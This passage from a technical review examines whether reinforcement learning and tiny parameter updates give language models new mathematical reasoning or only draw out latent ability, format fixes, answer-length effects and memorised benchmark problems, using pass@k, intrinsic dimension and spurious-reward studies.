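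This is a problem for a test that Gröger and colleagues propose. They count an ability as already present, rather than memorised, if adding a constant vector is enough to produce it on inputs outside the training data. The multipliers and additions in Frankle and colleagues' networks are also the same for every image and work on new images. An only slightly looser test would therefore count image recognition as already present in random weights.

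Transformers can do something similar. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of small transformers at random values. They trained only the input tables, which turn tokens and positions into activations, and the output table, which turns activations into token scores. Networks with activations of 1,024 numbers learned, with perfect accuracy, to add ten-digit numbers, add modulo 199 (keeping only the remainder after division by 199), find a marked item in a list and check whether parentheses balance.

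Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before any training. But for modular addition, part of the algorithm was in the trained tables. Training arranged the vectors for the numbers in a circle, a layout that fully trained networks also use because it turns addition into rotation. The random layers also had to be wide. With activations of only 16 numbers, accuracy on modular addition was 1.3%.

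These networks needed many more trained parameters than TinyLoRA's 13. By Zhong and Andreas's formula, the tables contain roughly 400,000 parameters for modular addition and 70,000 for parentheses, which need only four symbols. Even Frankle and colleagues' 8,300 parameters would hold about 133,000 bits at 16 bits each, more than 600 times TinyLoRA's 208 bits and enough to store a large part of a solution. The random networks show that training a tiny share of a model's parameters proves nothing about latent ability, but they don't refute the argument based on TinyLoRA's 208 bits.

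### Intrinsic dimension

The smallest number of trained parameters that is enough for a task is called its intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues proposed a way to measure it in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). Start with a model whose D weights form a list θ₀. Pick a small number d, draw a fixed random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and set the weights to

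θ = θ₀ + Pz

The method then trains only z, a list of d numbers, and repeats this with larger values of d until the score reaches some share, usually 90%, of the score from full training. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension. TinyLoRA works similarly, but it takes its directions of change partly from the model's own weight matrices.

A low intrinsic dimension means that good solutions are plentiful, not that the starting model is one of them. A random straight line through a room will almost certainly miss a thin wire, but if extended far enough it will hit a wall, because the line's one dimension and the wall's two add up to the room's three. Similarly, in a space of D dimensions, a random search in d dimensions will probably meet a set of good solutions with s dimensions if d + s is at least D. A search with a small d is therefore likely to succeed only if s is large.

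Li and colleagues found that the dimension could be low even when training started from random weights. A classifier of handwritten digits with about 200,000 weights needed only about 750 trained numbers. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to pretrained models. With 200 trained numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at recognising paraphrases. The dimension also fell as pretraining went on, which is better evidence about pretraining than any single low value because the task is the same at each stage.

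The 90% rule can mislead when the starting model is already good. A model that goes from 76% to 95% has 80% of its final score before training begins, so it makes more sense to measure how much of the gain a small update recovers. By that measure, Morris and colleagues needed 120 numbers to recover 95% of the improvement on GSM8K.

### Random changes to pretrained weights

If good solutions are plentiful enough, random guessing should find them. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of noisy copies that beat the original by a given margin rose steadily with model size. On some tasks, most noisy copies did better than the original. Copies that improved at one task tended to get worse at others, and Gan and Isola describe the variants close to a large pretrained model as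 a "thicket" of specialists.

RandOpt is a training method based on this finding. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, tests each on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 and answers each new problem by a vote among them. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the models trained by reinforcement learning gave only one answer per problem in this comparison, and they also improved when a vote over 50 of their answers was used.

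These updates can take even fewer bits than TinyLoRA's. Anyone with the random number generator can recreate a noisy copy from its position in the list, and choosing one copy out of 5,000 takes just over 12 bits. Choosing 50 takes about 400. However, a single copy performed much worse than 50. Part of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, 19.0 points of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

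The gains may not depend on specialists. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains, then left the weights unchanged and added noise only to the model's final token scores. Each "copy" was then the same model with a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, applied at every step of every problem. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH500. Both noise methods used the best 50 of 1,000 copies.

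| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer from the original model | 63.3% |
| Noise in all weights, then voting | 74.7% |
| Voting over ordinary random samples | 77.7% |
| Noise in token scores, then voting | 81.3% |

A random preference for certain tokens contains no mathematics, so the correct answers must come from the frozen model. Voting over ordinary samples also beat adding noise to the weights. This suggests that, on many problems where the model's single answer was wrong, it was already producing the correct answer more often than any wrong one, which is evidence of ability that is latent by sampling. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful specialists may still exist near the pretrained weights, but the gains do not require them.

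They also measured how close the effect of the weight noise was to linear. At the noise level they used, a linear estimate of the token scores correctly predicted 90% of the changes in the model's top choice. With six times as much noise, it predicted only 25%.

Selection can also make a weak model look better than it is. On a test of classifying chemical reactions, voting over ordinary samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never scored above 6.9%, while selecting noisy copies raised the score to 24.9%. But the selected copies answered with the most common class 76% of the time, and always giving that answer would have scored 31.9%.

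### What a short update guarantees

A short update can also show that a gain is real. Take one model chosen in advance and test it on m randomly drawn problems. The chance that its score overstates its true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). If training can choose from 2^C models, where C is the length of the update in bits, the chance that any of them gets so lucky is at most 2^C times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for t gives

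t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a 5% risk of being wrong, t is about 0.10. A model that solved 91% of its training problems after a 13-number update should therefore solve at least about 81% of new problems of the same kind.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with extra terms for updates of different lengths and for the randomness of sampled answers. They applied it to Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. After training with a teacher, they rounded each update's 3,984 numbers to five possible values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed models' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The largest margin over the base model was on database queries, where the base model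 scored only about 5% and answers had to follow a strict format.

Compression left at most about two bits per number. At that rate, Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers would carry about 26 bits instead of 208. But on a smaller model, they got better results by storing each number at 32 bits, even among updates of the same total size, so precision may matter more with so few numbers.

Zhu and colleagues say that their results show new capabilities, while the bit count suggests that most of what the model needed was already there. These conclusions are compatible. The bound shows that the trained model does better on problems it has not seen, but not where the ability came from. It does not count the frozen weights, the random matrices or the teacher's training, because none of them affects the number of models to choose from. The guarantee would be the same if 13 numbers could make a random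 network solve 91% of the training problems.

### Trying the same update on models that lack the ability

A frozen model consists of an architecture and pretrained weights, and the update's bit count does not show which of them supplied the ability. Researchers could find out by applying the same tiny update to models that differ only in what they have learned, such as untrained networks, early checkpoints and models pretrained on text with the mathematics removed. If 13 numbers helped these models just as much, the small size of the update would be no evidence that pretraining had supplied the ability.

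Some experiments partly provide this control. Gan and Isola tried RandOpt on untrained networks of various sizes, and accuracy stayed near zero. They also tested whether a small network could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, 1,000 random changes to its weights hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some of the changed copies continued the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so the changes didn't improve it. Gröger and colleagues came closer to the control for language models by testing OLMo-2 checkpoints, but their tests didn't cover long chains of thought. None of these experiments applied TinyLoRA to mathematics problems at different stages of pretraining.

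Such an experiment could not rely on rewards alone, because the weakest models might never earn any. Feedback from a teacher on every token, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, would test each checkpoint more fairly. The experiment should also try a much larger update on the same checkpoints. Suppose an early checkpoint succeeded only with the larger update, while a later one needed an update of just 13 numbers. Pretraining between the two checkpoints would then probably have supplied what the larger update had to teach the earlier one.

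## How much of the gain is format, length or memorised problems?

An automatic grader gives credit only when the right number appears in a specific place. If a model works out that Natalia sold 72 clips but puts the number mid-sentence, a grader that checks only boxed answers marks the problem wrong. Training can then raise the score just by teaching the model to box its answers. Scores also rise when a model learns to finish before it runs out of tokens, or becomes more likely to recite a solution it saw in pretraining. Each of these changes is simple enough that a small update might produce it, and none requires better reasoning.

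### Putting the answer where the grader looks

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and graded every answer twice to separate format from reasoning. Strict grading, which matched the reward, required the right number inside an answer tag or a box. Lenient grading accepted the right final number in any format.

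| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short GRPO run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

The short run more than tripled strict accuracy, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the lenient gain is four answers and could easily be chance. On one GSM8K problem, the model reached the correct answer, 7, both before and after training, and training only added the tag around it.

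Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. Venhoff and colleagues had used the same method to find types of reasoning step, but Du and colleagues used 12,288 directions, or features. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from every stage of training, so that each feature stood for the same direction at every checkpoint.

The features that grew stronger mostly responded to layout and notation, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, arithmetic operators and the marks around a formula. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Adding the strengthened directions to the untrained model's activations (the steering in the table) had about the same effect as the short run, while adding random directions did not.

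Longer training produced a larger gain. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in that test. Format cannot explain those 10.8 points, but the test had so few problems that the true gain could be much smaller.

Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. A constant intervention was enough to make the model use the format before reinforcement learning, but holding the arithmetic features at a chosen level raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning.

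With a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they collected the 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples. A single sample was correct 23.5% of the time on average, which is too often for lucky guesses, so the ability to solve these problems was latent by sampling. These are grade-school problems, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

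### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

The untrained model could already solve this problem with high probability. It could also do nearly all of another problem that worked well for training, about the pressure of wind on a sail. It usually got every step before the last, a cube root, right, and 57.8% of its attempts ended with the correct value, 12.7 (the reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong). Nearly every other problem tested also raised MATH500 accuracy by 30 points or more when used alone, except those on which the model hardly ever earned a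 reward.

If training on almost any problem works, it is probably teaching something that all problems share. The conference version of the paper reports that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500, and 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on average across six benchmarks, go beyond format correction. Format therefore accounts for 77% of the gain on MATH500 and 61% of the average gain. Wang and colleagues attribute a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set to format.

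The rest of the gain is harder to explain. The model trained on the sail problem was solving it almost every time by step 100, yet its benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Each step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, so training continued on different ways of writing the same solution. In another run, Wang and colleagues gave no reward for correct answers and only trained the model to spread its probability over more tokens. MATH500 accuracy still rose by 27.4 points, close to the 29 they attribute to format.

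### Starting scores that are too low

A lower starting score makes the gain look larger, as the two GSM8K baselines in Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA paper show. One common cause of a low starting score is the chat template, the standard text that developers put around a question so that a model treats it as part of a conversation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen's base models on MATH500, presumably because the models had never learned to use it. Much of the apparent progress under reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it reached with greedy decoding and no template.

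Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training.

Du and colleagues tested worked examples on a model before and after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the examples raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0%. On MATH500, the examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. The examples therefore leave about one point of the GSM8K gain from reinforcement learning unexplained, but 16 points of the MATH500 gain. The MATH500 figure may be too high, because the same examples lowered the trained model's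 score to 45.0%, so they were evidently poor prompts for harder problems.

### Finishing before the limit

A model that writes long chains of thought can also lose points by reaching the token limit before it answers. This probably explains Khan and colleagues' largest gains.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which that training had started. The starting models already wrote long chains of thought, so they were not base models. Yang sampled eight answers per problem from each model, at token limits from about 4,000 to 64,000. The problems came from physics, MATH500 and recent mathematics competitions.

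A model's score is the share of answers that it finishes, f, multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct, a. The change in score then splits into two parts:

change = (f₂ − f₁) × a₂ + f₁ × (a₂ − a₁)

where 1 means before training and 2 means after. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers before training and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After training it finishes 90% and gets 82% of those right, for a score of 73.8%. Of the 25.8 points gained, 24.6 come from finishing more often and 1.2 from what Yang calls reliability, being right more often once finished.

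At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores, counting losses as well as gains, came from changes in whether models finished their answers. Most of this change disappeared when the starting models had a higher limit. On problems where reinforcement learning had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, a higher limit closed most of the gap.

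Reinforcement learning can lengthen answers as well as shorten them. When the length limit in training is generous, longer attempts can earn more reward, and the trained model may then do worse under a tight limit. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished only 65% of its answers within about 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for the Qwen base model it was trained from.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under length limits that their starting models already met at least 93% of the time. Their gain came almost entirely from reliability, which rose in all 16 and added an average of 3.2 points on physics. On competition problems, reliability added about eight points for models that seldom ran out of space to answer. Some of the gain therefore remains after correcting for length, and these models had become better at solving problems in the ordinary sense. A little of the remaining gain came from format.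 Yang examined 40 physics problems on which training had improved reliability and found that on 12 of them the right and wrong answers differed only in form or grading. Across 16 of the models, however, a more lenient grader reduced the reliability gain by only about 8%.

Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, so luck explains many of the problems that appear newly solved. To correct for this, Yang subtracted the starting model's score on problems that the trained model had failed eight times. The remaining gain, which Yang calls reach, was at most 2.1 points on every set of problems.

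Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these and solved 87. After more sampling and a check of the written solutions, only five of the 144 still seemed to show physics that the starting model lacked. Yang also used a language model to study 28 problems where training had improved reliability for reasons other than the form of the answer. It looked for the step that made the difference and identified 26, all of which appeared in the starting model's own attempts. The starting model often wrote the step but failed to carry it through.

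The definition of reach favours a low number. A problem could not count as newly solved if the starting model left even one attempt at it unfinished. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model had never answered correctly but had left unfinished at least once. Counting these as unsolved by the starting model would raise the reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points. The starting models had also learned from stronger models to write long solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add than in a base model.

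### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Even when none of these reasons explains a rise in accuracy, the chain of thought may have little to do with it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut chains short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. They then compared the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full chain. If the probability is much the same from the start, the answer was already determined before the model wrote the steps.

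Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the chain of thought mattered less to the answer after reinforcement learning than before, and on 18 it hardly mattered by the end. They then trained the model to answer directly. On the puzzles where the chain mattered little, it improved about as much as it had with the chain, or more. Where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points, the chain reliably became more important. Higher scores and longer chains are therefore not enough to conclude that a model has learned to reason in writing. The model was not necessarily guessing, since it can compute an answer in its layers without writing down the steps.

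### Problems from the pretraining text

Developers collect pretraining text from the web, where many benchmark problems appear alongside their solutions. To test whether Qwen2.5 had memorised any, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH500 problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

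The age of the test made a large difference to how many problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of. It completed six of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025 or from a 100-problem benchmark released in May 2025. Some older tests also seem to be clean, as it completed only one of 272 Minerva problems. The results are hard to explain without memorisation, since being good at mathematics would not let a model guess the exact wording of a question.

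A model that has memorised a problem may still get it wrong under a particular prompt or answer format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) asks why Qwen's initial accuracy was limited if it had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was already likely to produce the correct answer but unlikely to use the required format, so training on the format let it give the answer it had memorised. If so, the same gain would come from both learning the format and having memorised the answer.

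Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, so that no model could have memorised the test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions, with a reward that depended on how close its answer was, and tested it on 300 others. Its score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards can therefore improve Qwen's multi-step calculation without help from memorised problems. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, trained in the same way, did not pass the best of its own 16 earlier attempts.

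### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the rewards used in training don't depend on getting the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding the right format regardless of the answer added 13.8 points, and rewarding wrong answers added 24.1. Format can therefore account for nearly half of the ordinary gain in this model, but it doesn't explain all of the gain from random rewards. Random rewards often produced no gain in Llama3 or OLMo2.

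Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Without clipping, random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, and the pushes should cancel. Once the probability has changed by more than, say, 20%, clipping blocks pushes that would take it further from its old value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. If it falls below the lower limit of 0.68, only upward pushes count. The upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks upward pushes. This gives tokens that were already likely a slight upward bias. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward biases largely cancel.

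What the bias strengthens depends on the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote its reasoning as computer code, which was never run, in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues think this habit helps explain the gain, while Wu and colleagues think the bias mainly strengthened memorised solutions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on their random expressions, random rewards gave unstable gains that were marginal at best and even smaller on the longer expressions, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

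They conclude that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the cause. That goes too far, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. AIME 2025 is more like MATH500, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared there too, though a test with 30 problems can easily miss a modest gain. The review considers the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It cites one that found the clipping bias too small to matter, as well as gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability. It also argues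 that its own training problems were not in Qwen's pretraining data, but the test problems could still have been.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the newest experiment, in which a version of OLMo-2 was trained on prompts with random tokens in place of the question and rewarded by coin toss. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The result was sharply different when the prompt contained only random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. The models could not have learned any mathematics from these prompts, but they could have become more consistent at following the instruction.

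Coin tosses contain no information about mathematics, so whatever the model got right afterwards must have come from its existing weights. This is even stronger evidence than TinyLoRA's 208 bits that training can work by steering a model towards what it already holds. But the weights also hold memorised solutions and a habit of showing one's work, and steering the model towards either would raise its score. This problem affects TinyLoRA directly, because AIME 2024 and AMC accounted for most of the average gain that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to get from training 13 numbers. When Wu and colleagues gave the base version of that model the first 60% of each question, it could complete 13% of the AIME 2024 problems and 34% of a set of AMC problems.

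## Does the base model solve the same problems if it is sampled many times?

If a model regularly solves a problem after training, single-attempt scores do not show whether it could sometimes solve that problem before. To find out, researchers sample many answers per problem from the model before and after training and compare pass@k.

### Estimating pass@k

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ needs the model's true success probability p, which nobody knows. Suppose a researcher draws n answers to a problem and c of them are correct. The standard estimate is

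pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 0.5. Putting c/n = 0.25 in place of p in the original formula would give 0.44. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimate above is right on average whatever p is. It still becomes rough as k approaches n. At k = n it is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky answer decides the whole problem.

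A model can be much worse than another at k = 1 and better at large k. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per sample of solving each of 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is 1.6%, but its pass@256 is about 80%, because 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ is 0.994. A trained model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the others scores 70% at every k. The base model overtakes it after about 103 samples. If the base model can solve everything the trained model can, training has made the model reliable on 70% of the problems and unable to solve another 10% that it could sometimes solve before.

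### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (April 2025) reported this pattern across many models and tasks in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions of each that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO. They also included two RLVR models that do well on AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They sampled 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

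The models trained with reinforcement learning led when each problem was sampled once (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the reinforcement-learning model's initial lead of nearly 30 points disappeared. Programming problems and problems with diagrams gave similar curves, but the starting models in those tests had already been through instruction tuning or distillation.

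The base and trained models solve mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not, and failed to solve four that the base model did.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, and tracked its scores on other problems during training.

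| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. Pass@256 hardly changed during those steps and fell later. Yue and colleagues say that base models consistently win at large k, but in their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three did so on Omni-MATH. The evidence better supports the claim that reinforcement learning improved pass@k very little at large k, and that long training on a narrow set of problems lowered it.

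Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives each token of a text. A perplexity of 1.25 means an average probability of 0.8. The base model and the trained model each wrote 16 answers to two AIME problems, and the researchers calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. Perplexity for the trained model's answers was at the low end of the range for the base model's own, so they were at least as predictable to the base model as its usual answers.

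Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is a poor measure of how often a model succeeds. Any particular 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.25 has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, whether it is right or wrong. The model's success rate is the combined probability of all the correct answers, and estimating it requires sampling.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns from the teacher, whereas RLVR stays within what the base model can already do. However, the distilled and RLVR models in this comparison differed in their training problems as well as their training methods.

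### Problems gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *The Invisible Leash* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, with SFT on worked solutions and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then drew 256 answers per test problem and counted which problems each trained model had gained or lost relative to the untrained one.

| Problem set | Untrained pass@256 | After SFT | After DAPO | SFT gained / lost | DAPO gained / lost |
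|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

With one attempt per problem on Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, DAPO was almost 12 points behind. This supports Yue and colleagues' contrast and suggests that the worked solutions contained something that the model's own attempts and a right-or-wrong reward did not provide.

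Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it within 256 samples. In two rounds of 256 samples, it would therefore solve the problem in only one round nearly half the time. But chance produces about as many gains as losses, so an imbalance such as 25 gained and 61 lost is still informative.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested eight released models, most with thousands of samples per problem, and all eight also lost more problems than they gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had unusually long reinforcement learning, had the largest loss. It gained 48 problems and lost 175 out of about 3,400. The two 14-billion-parameter models had much smaller net losses; one gained 8 and lost 23, and the other gained 16 and lost 23. ProRL's starting model had already learned long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, so its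 results concern what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model rather than to a base model.

Training can have a large practical benefit even when the trained model solves no problems that its starting model can't solve with many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with a single attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and its starting model 40%.

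Counts like these depend on the number of samples. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every possible text, including any solution, is already in the base model's distribution. *The Invisible Leash* therefore calls a problem accessible only if the model's success probability exceeds a stated threshold. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its success probability is probably below 0.04%, but the failures don't show how far below.

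The crossing also appears in newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and sampled 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from the model before and after training. Training raised the score at k = 1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model still led at k = 128, by 57.1% to 52.5%, but the two were level at about 61% at k = 256. With Qwen3-8B, the base model was slightly ahead at k = 256.

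Zhang and colleagues then used the trained model's token wherever the two 4-billion-parameter models disagreed, as Akgül and colleagues had done, but randomly sampled the other 96% or so of tokens from the base model. This hybrid nearly matched the trained model at k = 1 and solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, six percentage points more than either model alone, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Evidently, choosing a few tokens better doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve, so the trained model's own pass@256 understates what it had learned.

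### Lucky guesses

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of solving a given problem within 1,000 attempts. With the 1,024 samples that Yue and colleagues drew for AIME, it would solve about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as their trained model did. With the 8,192 samples used in *The Invisible Leash*, it would solve practically all of them. That paper found that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and ProRL solved 83.3%, but we can learn very little about reasoning from these scores unless someone also reads the solutions.

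Guessing probably helps base models more than trained ones because base models' answers vary more, although neither kind guesses uniformly. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, and their trained model gave 8.0.

Results on programming problems are good evidence against this objection. A program has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had written at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes get right without any working. Of the remaining hard problems, the base model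 had a sound chain for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

It isn't always clear whether a solution's reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct answers, one of them to a question about the possessions of 900 residents. Its method is right, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and the final answer, 73, is correct.

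### Requiring a correct chain of thought

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CoT-Pass@K. This measure uses the same estimator as Pass@K but counts an answer only if it is correct and follows from a correct chain of thought. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B on five sets of problems, with up to 1,024 samples per problem.

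On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of k. The AIME 2025 result is particularly useful because those problems were published after the base model's training data was collected. There was little difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few samples. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

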